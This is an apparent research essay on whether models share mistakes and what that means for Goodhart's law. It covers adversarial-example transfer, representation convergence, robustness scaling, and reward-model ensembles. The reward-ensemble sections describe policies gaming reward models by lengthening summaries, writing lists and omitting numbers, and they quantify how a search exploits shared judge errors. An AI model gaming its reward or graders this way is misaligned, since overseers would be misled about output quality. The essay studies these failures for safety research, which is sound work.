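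If we count only cases where both networks gave the same wrong label, the other ResNets repeated about 43–55% of the original's mistakes and the transformers about a third. This count is more useful for Goodhart's law because an optimizer that needs a high tree score from both networks gains little from an image that one labels a tree and the other a truck. A third is still far more than independent errors would produce, since two networks choosing at random among nine wrong labels would agree only one time in nine.

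Attacks can also transfer very poorly between models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests networks that detect what has changed between two satellite images of the same place. Attacks succeeded 88% of the time on the network they were made for but only 4% of the time on the others. The highest transfer rate, 27%, was between two networks that use the same type of image encoder. Differences in design gave a good deal of protection here.

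But a low average success rate can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker can try examples made against many models. If each example has an independent 15% chance of success, at least one in ten will work about 80% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that tests with a single source model can greatly understate the danger. Pooled attacks averaged a 64% success rate, even without sources that shared the target's core network or had been trained on all of its manipulated images. Trying many sources is a form of optimization pressure, so the shared mistakes that matter are those an attacker can still exploit after a long search.

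### When the picture itself has changed

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks transfer well between adversarially trained models. If natural features have fewer errors in common, these attacks should transfer poorly, because adversarial training should favour natural features by discouraging a network from relying on faint patterns that people can't see. They used 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For the main comparison, they altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs to fool four of the smaller architectures, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels, and tested the altered images on eight larger ones. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy on these images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

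| Models used to make the examples | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained models resisted adversarial examples generated from standard models better than standard models did, but they failed badly on those generated from one another. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives models similar robust features, so they share a weakness.

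Two models may also get the same attacked image wrong because the attack damaged what the picture shows. A change of 16 levels is 6% of the full brightness range, which can be enough to do this. If an attack removes much of what makes a photograph look like a dog, two models that both stop labeling it a dog may be responding correctly to the lost evidence rather than sharing a mistake. This is especially plausible for adversarially trained models, because an attack on one may have to alter visible features to succeed. The study also counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, and general damage to an image can easily cause one.

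Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tried to separate shared weaknesses from damage to the images. They used only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack, and in their main test they allowed changes of at most 4 levels. With a limit of 16 levels, the best of seven attack methods transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to three other standard classifiers 72% of the time. With a limit of 4, the best method transferred 14% of the time. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, the best method succeeded 12% of the time with a limit of 16 levels, and most methods almost never did.

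Among four adversarially trained classifiers, simple attacks with 4 levels transferred 5.8% of the time on average. These classifiers are hard to fool even directly, so it is fairer to compare each transfer rate with the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Transferred attacks were between a tenth and a third as effective as direct ones. The classifiers do share a weakness, but it is much smaller than an accuracy of 13% suggests.

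Wang and colleagues also mapped which colour values in an image would raise each network's error if increased, which would lower it, and which hardly mattered. The maps of different standard networks had almost nothing in common. Those of adversarially trained networks partly matched, even across architectures, and concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. How a network was trained mattered more than its architecture. Attacks transferred poorly even between two ResNet-50s when one had standard training and the other adversarial training, with the simplest method succeeding 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

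Purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it, shared much larger weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested eight, which used blurring, compression or a generative model. An attack optimized against a ninth purifier, with changes of at most 4 levels, succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time against the eight. This shows that different kinds of purifier can fail to stop the same attack. It doesn't show that separate classifiers share errors, because the purifiers all fed the same classifier.

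Small limits on pixel changes make it much less likely that the picture's content has really changed, but they also exclude most of what a strong optimizer would do. A program that builds an image from random pixels, or rearranges a real landscape, isn't limited to changes of 4 levels. When changes are large, the number of altered pixels no longer indicates whether the content is the same, and models that agree could be making the same mistake or could both be right. Someone has to look at the images to find out. If two networks both label a hundred optimized images as containing a tree, and people see a tree in forty of them, the networks share sixty mistakes and the search has succeeded in the other forty.

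## Do models become harder to fool as their representations converge?

Networks tend to represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable. If this is because they are approaching natural abstractions, and natural abstractions have fewer errors for a search to exploit, then more capable networks should be harder to fool.

### How to compare two representations

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking whether both represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. They can't compare internal activity neuron by neuron, because networks can differ in size and store the same information in different neurons.

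One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs that network $A$ represents most similarly to it, and let $N_B(i)$ be the same for network $B$. With $n$ inputs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of the ten photographs that $A$ places closest to a photograph of an oak are also among $B$'s ten, the oak scores 0.4. The measure also works when $A$ takes photographs as input and $B$ takes their captions. With $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, two unrelated networks score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

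Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes all the inputs into account, not just the nearest ones. Let $R$ and $R'$ be tables of the two networks' activities, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron and an average of zero in every column. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R \rVert^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert \, \lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. It is 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

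### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar. But the score for this overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with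 some noise or poor agreement.

Representations may converge for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world where every event has exactly one picture and one caption. A learner there practises telling whether two observations happened close together in time. With enough data, a learner of this kind represents observations $a$ and $b$ by lists of numbers $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ such that

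$$f(a) \cdot f(b) \;=\; \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. If lightning and thunder coincide eight times as often as they would by chance, the right side is $\log 8 + c$ for both a learner that sees pictures and one that reads captions. Both therefore learn the same similarities, up to a constant.

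Like the theorems about natural latents, this result doesn't constrain how either learner would represent static that never occurs.

### How much convergence is there?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw scores can exaggerate convergence. If $R$ and $R'$ contain only independent random numbers, with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons each, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers this baseline, but wider networks still tend to look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

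Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Networks' representations therefore increasingly match in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is not simply between local and global similarity.

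Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be only loosely related to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. Both models group cars together, but within that group the vision model may sort them by pose and the language model by make. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

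Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models levels off among recent language models, even as their scores on reasoning tests rise. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions but 0.66 for detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. They compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so they too measured only coarse agreement.

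Several critics think the networks converge because they learn from the same human-made data. Koepke and colleagues write that broad agreement on categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity of language models to shared data and architecture, and reports a higher CKA for untrained networks (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612). Since CKA can be high for unrelated representations, this comparison mostly shows that a raw score means little. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), which derives perfect agreement in an idealized setting, cites an earlier result that models trained on completely unrelated data do not align. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often design systems to imitate people.

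Networks trained on shared data could still be learning natural abstractions, since photographs taken by many people show real trees. But the photographs also reflect human habits, such as putting the subject in the middle, so agreement between networks doesn't show whether they have learned natural abstractions or those habits.

### Does size alone bring robustness?

The most encouraging figures come from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 vision models. Attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A tenfold increase in training data reduced their success rate by only 3 points, and by less than 1 point after controlling for model size. But the attacks recoloured the pictures, covered them with patterns or replaced them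 with artistic versions. None searched for a particular model's weaknesses, so these results provide little evidence about optimized inputs.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) allows a better comparison. The table gives its figures for ImageNet accuracy before and after an optimized attack, for networks with standard training and for the same architectures with adversarial training. The attack is so weak that, if it changed every colour value equally, each would move by about a sixth of one level on the 0–255 scale.

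| Network | Parameters | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 20.3% | 67.4% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 75.8% | 26.0% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 77.0% | 29.4% | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 73.7% | 10.9% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 223 million | 77.9% | 32.7% | 77.1% | 72.8% |

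With standard training, accuracy under attack rises by 12 points from the smallest ResNet to the largest, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in size. Much of that gain reflects better accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training adds about 40 to 51 points, depending on the network. If the ResNet trend continued, matching this through size alone would take more than 10,000 times as many parameters. VGG-16 is also much easier to fool than smaller networks of a different design. On CIFAR-10's small images, an attack of the same total size left every standard network, large or small, below 3% accuracy.

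The same is true of models that combine images and text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models of several sizes with optimized attacks on images and on text. Only those with robust versions of both the image encoder and the text encoder withstood both kinds of attack.

For language models, the most thorough study is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 8 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, then searched for a short string of characters that would change a model's answer when added to the end of the text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was comparing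 the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Reward models don't become steadily more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

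### Why robust boundaries need larger networks

Model size matters more when training rewards robustness. Any boundary that separates the classes is enough to classify the training examples correctly. To resist attacks, the boundary must also be some distance from every example, which can require a more complicated shape.

Suppose two measurements describe each picture. A picture of a tree is at $(0,\ 0.9)$, and two pictures without trees are at $(-1,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 1)$. The straight line that best separates the tree picture from the other two is horizontal, at height 0.95. But it is only 0.05 from each picture, so an attacker can change any answer with a tiny shift. A network that can combine two lines could use vertical ones at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and label only the strip between them as a tree. Each picture is then 0.5 from the nearest boundary, ten times as far as with the single line.

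Both classifiers label all three pictures correctly, so standard training doesn't strongly favour the robust one, even in a large network. Adversarial training does, but a network that can draw only one line can't benefit. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a related advantage for simplified models that learn from examples in their prompt. In its comparison of defences that lower ordinary performance by the same amount, extra capacity reduced the harm from attacks the most.

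Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to become equally robust, although each round took more computing power. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacker inserted the string slightly before the end of the text. No model resisted reliably when the string came at the beginning, so even the large models had learned a fairly narrow defence.

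*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the same data to estimate how much computing power adversarial training needs to bring the success rate of attacks below 10%. The amount grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much, which is a smaller fraction of the computing power used in its original training than for the smaller model. But Howe and colleagues found that, at any given model size, attacks succeed more often if attacker and defender both double their computing power. This advantage shrinks as models grow, so defenders might eventually have the advantage instead.

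### Are more human-like networks harder to fool?

All of this evidence concerns size, which is only a rough proxy for convergence. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested similarity more directly, though they compared networks with human and animal vision rather than with one another. They scored 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks and attacked them by changing each colour value in an image by at most one level.

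Similarity to recordings from the visual cortex of primates explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to people's behaviour explained 7% for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with robustness to the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including those that test whether a model classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Robustness therefore seems to depend on which aspects of vision a network shares with people, and a high average similarity is poor evidence of it.

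Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven models whose design imitates an early stage of the visual system. Earlier work had found these models unusually robust, but they obscure the gradients that the attack program uses, so it couldn't run on them properly. Hoak and colleagues suspect that this also caused the earlier tests to overestimate the models' robustness.

### Robust networks resemble one another

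There is stronger evidence that making models harder to fool makes their representations converge. In the 2022 paper "If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All", Haydn Jones and colleagues reported that adversarially trained networks with different architectures represent ImageNet pictures very similarly, while standard networks do not.

They knew that a high similarity score can be misleading. In ordinary photographs, a dog's fur and a dog's ears appear together, so a network that detects only fur and one that detects only ears could represent the photographs in the same way. To separate such cues, they used image inversion. One starts with a seed picture $s$ of something else and changes it gradually so that the network represents it almost like a target picture $x$. If $f$ is the network's representation, the search minimizes

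$$\frac{\lVert f(s) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}.$$

The search mainly adds features that this network responds to. If the network detects only fur, the resulting picture should contain fur but no ears, and a network that relies on ears will not represent it as a dog. Two networks that represent each other's inverted pictures similarly are therefore likely to use the same cues.

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with CKA and three other measures of similarity. On ImageNet, all four confirmed that networks become more alike as they become more robust. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure, the overlap of nearest neighbours, rose significantly with robustness for ordinary pictures. For inverted pictures, similarity increased on all three datasets. So robust networks seem to use more of the same cues, but this doesn't always make their representations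 of ordinary pictures more alike.

As robustness rose, the networks' labels for ordinary pictures also matched less often. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, which leaves more room for mismatches, but the labels could still have matched much more often than they did. On ImageNet, by most of the measures, two robust networks' representations were more similar for pictures they labeled differently than for pictures they labeled the same.

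Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into a label. When they replaced that layer and trained only the new one, most of the networks agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones, though they lost some accuracy and robustness. Networks can therefore share a representation of fish but place the boundary between fish and other things differently, and that boundary matters as much as the representation to someone who wants to optimize a concept.

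### What a search finds in a robust network

When Klabunde and colleagues inverted standard networks, the resulting pictures looked almost exactly like the seed, although the networks represented them much like the target. Inverting robust networks produced pictures that contained recognizable parts of the target. With a fish as the target, optimization added the fish's fins and texture but left out the dark background.

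A simple bound helps explain the difference. Suppose that changing a picture by a distance $r$ never changes its representation by more than $Lr$. To move the representation by a distance $D$, a search must change the picture by at least $D/L$. Standard networks can have a very large $L$, so a faint pattern can be enough. Adversarial training lowers $L$, at least near the training pictures. If $L$ is fifty times smaller, the minimum change is fifty times larger. The search can then no longer rely on faint patterns and is left mostly with changes people can see.

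Recognizable parts, such as fins and scales, are an improvement over the static that a search tends to produce from an ordinary tree detector, but they don't necessarily form a whole object. A search for a high tree score could cover a picture with bark and leaves without forming a tree. A person looking at the picture can at least see which cues the search has exploited, which is hard to do with static.

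Robust training also seems to bring networks closer to human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests how well networks predict which pictures people consider similar. Robust versions of two families of vision models, CLIP and DINO, did better than the originals, even on pictures that had not been altered to fool them.

### Which causes which?

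Convergence alone can't make networks robust. Two exact copies of a fragile network have a similarity score of 1, and the same noise fools both. Converging on something natural could make networks robust, but similarity scores don't show what the networks have converged on. Most tests of convergence also use ordinary pictures and captions, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs that a network handles worst.

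Robustness brings some convergence, probably because it rules out many of the cues that work on ordinary pictures. Two networks that can't use faint patterns are therefore more likely to rely on the same remaining cues. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks are partly sensitive to the same meaningful regions of a picture. The convergence varies between datasets and doesn't extend to the final labels.

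Model size may be a common cause of convergence and robustness. Larger networks have more similar representations, at least coarsely, and they learn more from each round of adversarial training. But without such training their robustness is unreliable, so a designer can't expect a concept to become safe to optimize just because larger models increasingly share it. Agreement among robust networks is better evidence that a concept is natural, though these networks may also share weaknesses that the attacks used in training never exposed.

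## Do several reward models agree on the same mistakes?

Developers already optimize language models against reward models, and they can train several reward models for the same task. This allows a more direct test of the argument from convergence than attacks on image classifiers do. Suppose reward model $j$ gives an answer $x$ the score

$$r_j(x) = q(x) + c(x) + u_j(x),$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models make (a common-mode error) and $u_j$ is an error peculiar to model $j$. Averaging the scores keeps $q$ and $c$ but shrinks the peculiar errors. For example, if one model in five overrates answers that end with a question and all five overrate long answers, averaging cuts the first bonus to a fifth and leaves the second as it was.

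If learners converge on natural concepts and differ mainly in their quirks, $c$ should be small, and a search against the reward models' average should be nearly as safe as a search against quality itself. If $c$ is large, averaging will help for a while, but then the search will exploit the errors that remain.

### What ensembles achieve

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. They trained five proxies on the same data from the same pretrained network, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because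 human labellers disagree about that often.

With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with single proxies, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score.

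The success of the minimum supports the argument from convergence. An answer gets a high minimum only if all five models score it highly, so this rule fails only on mistakes that all five share, and best-of-12,500 sampling apparently found few of those.

But the test was a favourable one, because this set-up leaves out mistakes in the labels themselves, and every reward model can learn those.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the learners more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining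 seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

Differences in pretraining mattered more than differences in fine-tuning. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged the selected summaries against ordinary ones. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the answers that the others rated highest. Some exploitable errors therefore came from a single pretraining run and disappeared when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged over several runs, as the argument from convergence predicts.

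### Errors that survived

Other errors survived even in the most varied ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at what language models wrote after reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five differently pretrained reward models, and found several habits that the ensemble had not prevented:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. Three of the five reward models produced the same habit when used alone.
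- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nowhere near this long.
- A model trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. A summary that says little contains little that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near their training examples but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Penalizing disagreement may not help in that case. Suppose five reward models each add a bonus for length, and the bonus averages 0.010 points per character across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.002. For a summary 1,000 characters longer than usual, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting the standard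 deviation still leaves a bonus of 8 points, and the bonus keeps growing with length.

Length is also about as natural as a concept can be, since any learner can find it and every large part of a long text gives some evidence of it. The reward models shared this error because a simple, natural concept correlated with what people preferred. The same problem arises with "seems good", which many learners would also find.

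### Averaging weights

Another way to combine reward models is to average their weights into a single network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) argued in *WARM* that this favours shared features more strongly than averaging scores does.

In their simplified model, each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. A run that learns the feature both detects it and gives it a weight in the final layer, while other runs do neither. Averaging the scores of many runs therefore keeps the feature at strength $p_j$. Averaging the weights instead multiplies both the detection and the final-layer weight by $p_j$, so the feature's total strength is $p_j^2$. A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength either way, but a feature that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its strength with score averaging and only 4% with weight averaging.

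The experiments fit this account. When Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged one and was more accurate on new kinds of summary. Averaging the weights of two reward models also worked better than averaging their scores in reinforcement learning. A language model trained against a weight average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same kind of AI labeller that had produced the training preferences judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't reveal errors in the labels.

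This is some of the best evidence that model-specific features are worse targets than shared ones, because the method suppresses a feature more when fewer runs learn it. But the independent score that Ramé and colleagues used as a check still fell after enough optimization. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline but didn't raise the peak. The researchers also concede that if every reward model relies mostly on length, the average probably will too.

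Averaging weights works only if the networks start from the same pretraining, since otherwise weights in the same position can have unrelated functions in different networks. Weight averaging therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that helped ensembles most in the earlier result.

### How much can a search gain from a shared error?

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how shared errors limit an ensemble under optimization. The ensemble has $J$ judges, which can be reward models or language models asked to grade answers. If the judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation $r$, the correction given earlier for thermometers applies, and the judges count as $J_{\text{eff}} = J/(1 + (J-1)r)$ independent judges. With $r = 0.5$, five judges count as 1.67, and the count approaches 2 as more judges are added.

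To see what a search can do with the remaining error, suppose it picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers. Let $z_k$ be the ensemble's error on answer $k$, with variance $v = \sigma^2 / J_{\text{eff}}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one judge. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then for any positive $\lambda$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

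The right side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{2 v \log K}$. On average, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer by at most this bound, apart from any offset that is the same for every answer to a question. The chosen answer is worse than the best of the $K$ by at most twice the bound on average. The table gives the bound on overrating, in units of one judge's typical error.

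| Judges | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Five, independent | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited, independent | 0 | 0 |

Unlimited judges with correlation 0.5 have the same bound against 1,024 answers as a single judge has against 32. In general, unlimited judges with correlation $r$ have the same bound against $K$ answers as a single judge has against $K^r$. Adding judges therefore gives a fixed amount of protection, which a search can cancel by trying more answers.

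These upper limits can be loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the actual loss of quality was never more than 12% of its bound. The bounds don't apply to heavy-tailed errors.

### Why scores can't reveal a common error

It would help to measure the common-mode error and subtract it, but Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can do this from the judges' scores alone. Take any function $h(x)$ whose average over the possible answers is zero. If we add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same:

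$$r_j(x) = q(x) + e_j(x) = [q(x) + h(x)] + [e_j(x) - h(x)].$$

Suppose five reward models all score lists two points higher than paragraphs. Lists may really be two points better, or all five models may be wrong by two points. The scores and the disagreements between models would be the same either way, so adding more models of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

Testing whether reward models share mistakes requires an outside check, which has errors too. If we measure five reward models against a sixth, any error in the sixth looks like an error that the other five share. Two outside checks with independent errors would solve this problem, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that were not in the ensemble. The two models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions,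 which have no exact answer to check against.

Afrin and Shihab had two small language models write 32 answers to each prompt, used judges to pick one, and measured quality with a separate reward model. By that measure, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Using four judges instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. Some of the errors the judges seem to share may instead be errors in the separate reward model.

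Another test avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. Each of the 120 test problems had 32 candidate solutions. Choosing among them by the average score of five judges gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using single judges. But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the simple average. The language model that wrote the solutions was very weak, so these figures may not apply to stronger systems.

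### Correlated errors across language models

Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models, so it matters whether language models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

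Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 52\%$ of them. If the two agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. $\kappa$ rose with capability even among models from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

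Shared mistakes also distort grading, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. A model optimized against such a judge could be rewarded for mistakes it already makes, even before optimization produces new ones.

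Recent measurements show that models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them adds little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That correlation makes three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

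Even these figures can understate the danger, because the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on one question in eight. But if the third model is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong on one question in four.

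Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the estimate is rough. But a search for high scores would target exactly these cases, since no vote among the 67 answers can correct them.

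### Agreement as a sign of naturalness

Some of this agreement may occur because the models are right and the labels are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that 37 models all got wrong according to the answer key, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. Counting every shared disagreement with a label as a shared mistake therefore overestimates how often models make the same mistakes, especially when the models are capable and the labels are careless.

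Similarity could also rise with capability because learners lose their individual quirks first as they converge. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 40% of those cases, so they share mistakes on 12% of all questions. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 10% and give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases, so they share mistakes on 7%. The strong models share fewer mistakes in total, but a larger fraction of their remaining mistakes is shared. This is still bad for ensembles, because averaging removes less of the remaining error and a strong search needs only a few shared mistakes to exploit.

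Checking whether reward models agree is therefore more useful for rejecting features than for approving them. If only one of five reward models rewards a feature, the feature is probably a quirk, and the results on pretraining seeds and weight averaging suggest that removing such quirks makes the target safer to optimize. If all five reward it, it may be natural, but it may also be length, a habit of the labellers or a pattern in the models' shared training text.

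Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence when the models have more in common. Fine-tuning the same network five times tests little more than the effect of random seeds. Changing the pretraining tests more, but Eisenstein's differently pretrained models still learned from the same human preferences. Their agreement on lists shows that favoring lists was not a quirk of one pretraining run, but it doesn't show that people want lists.

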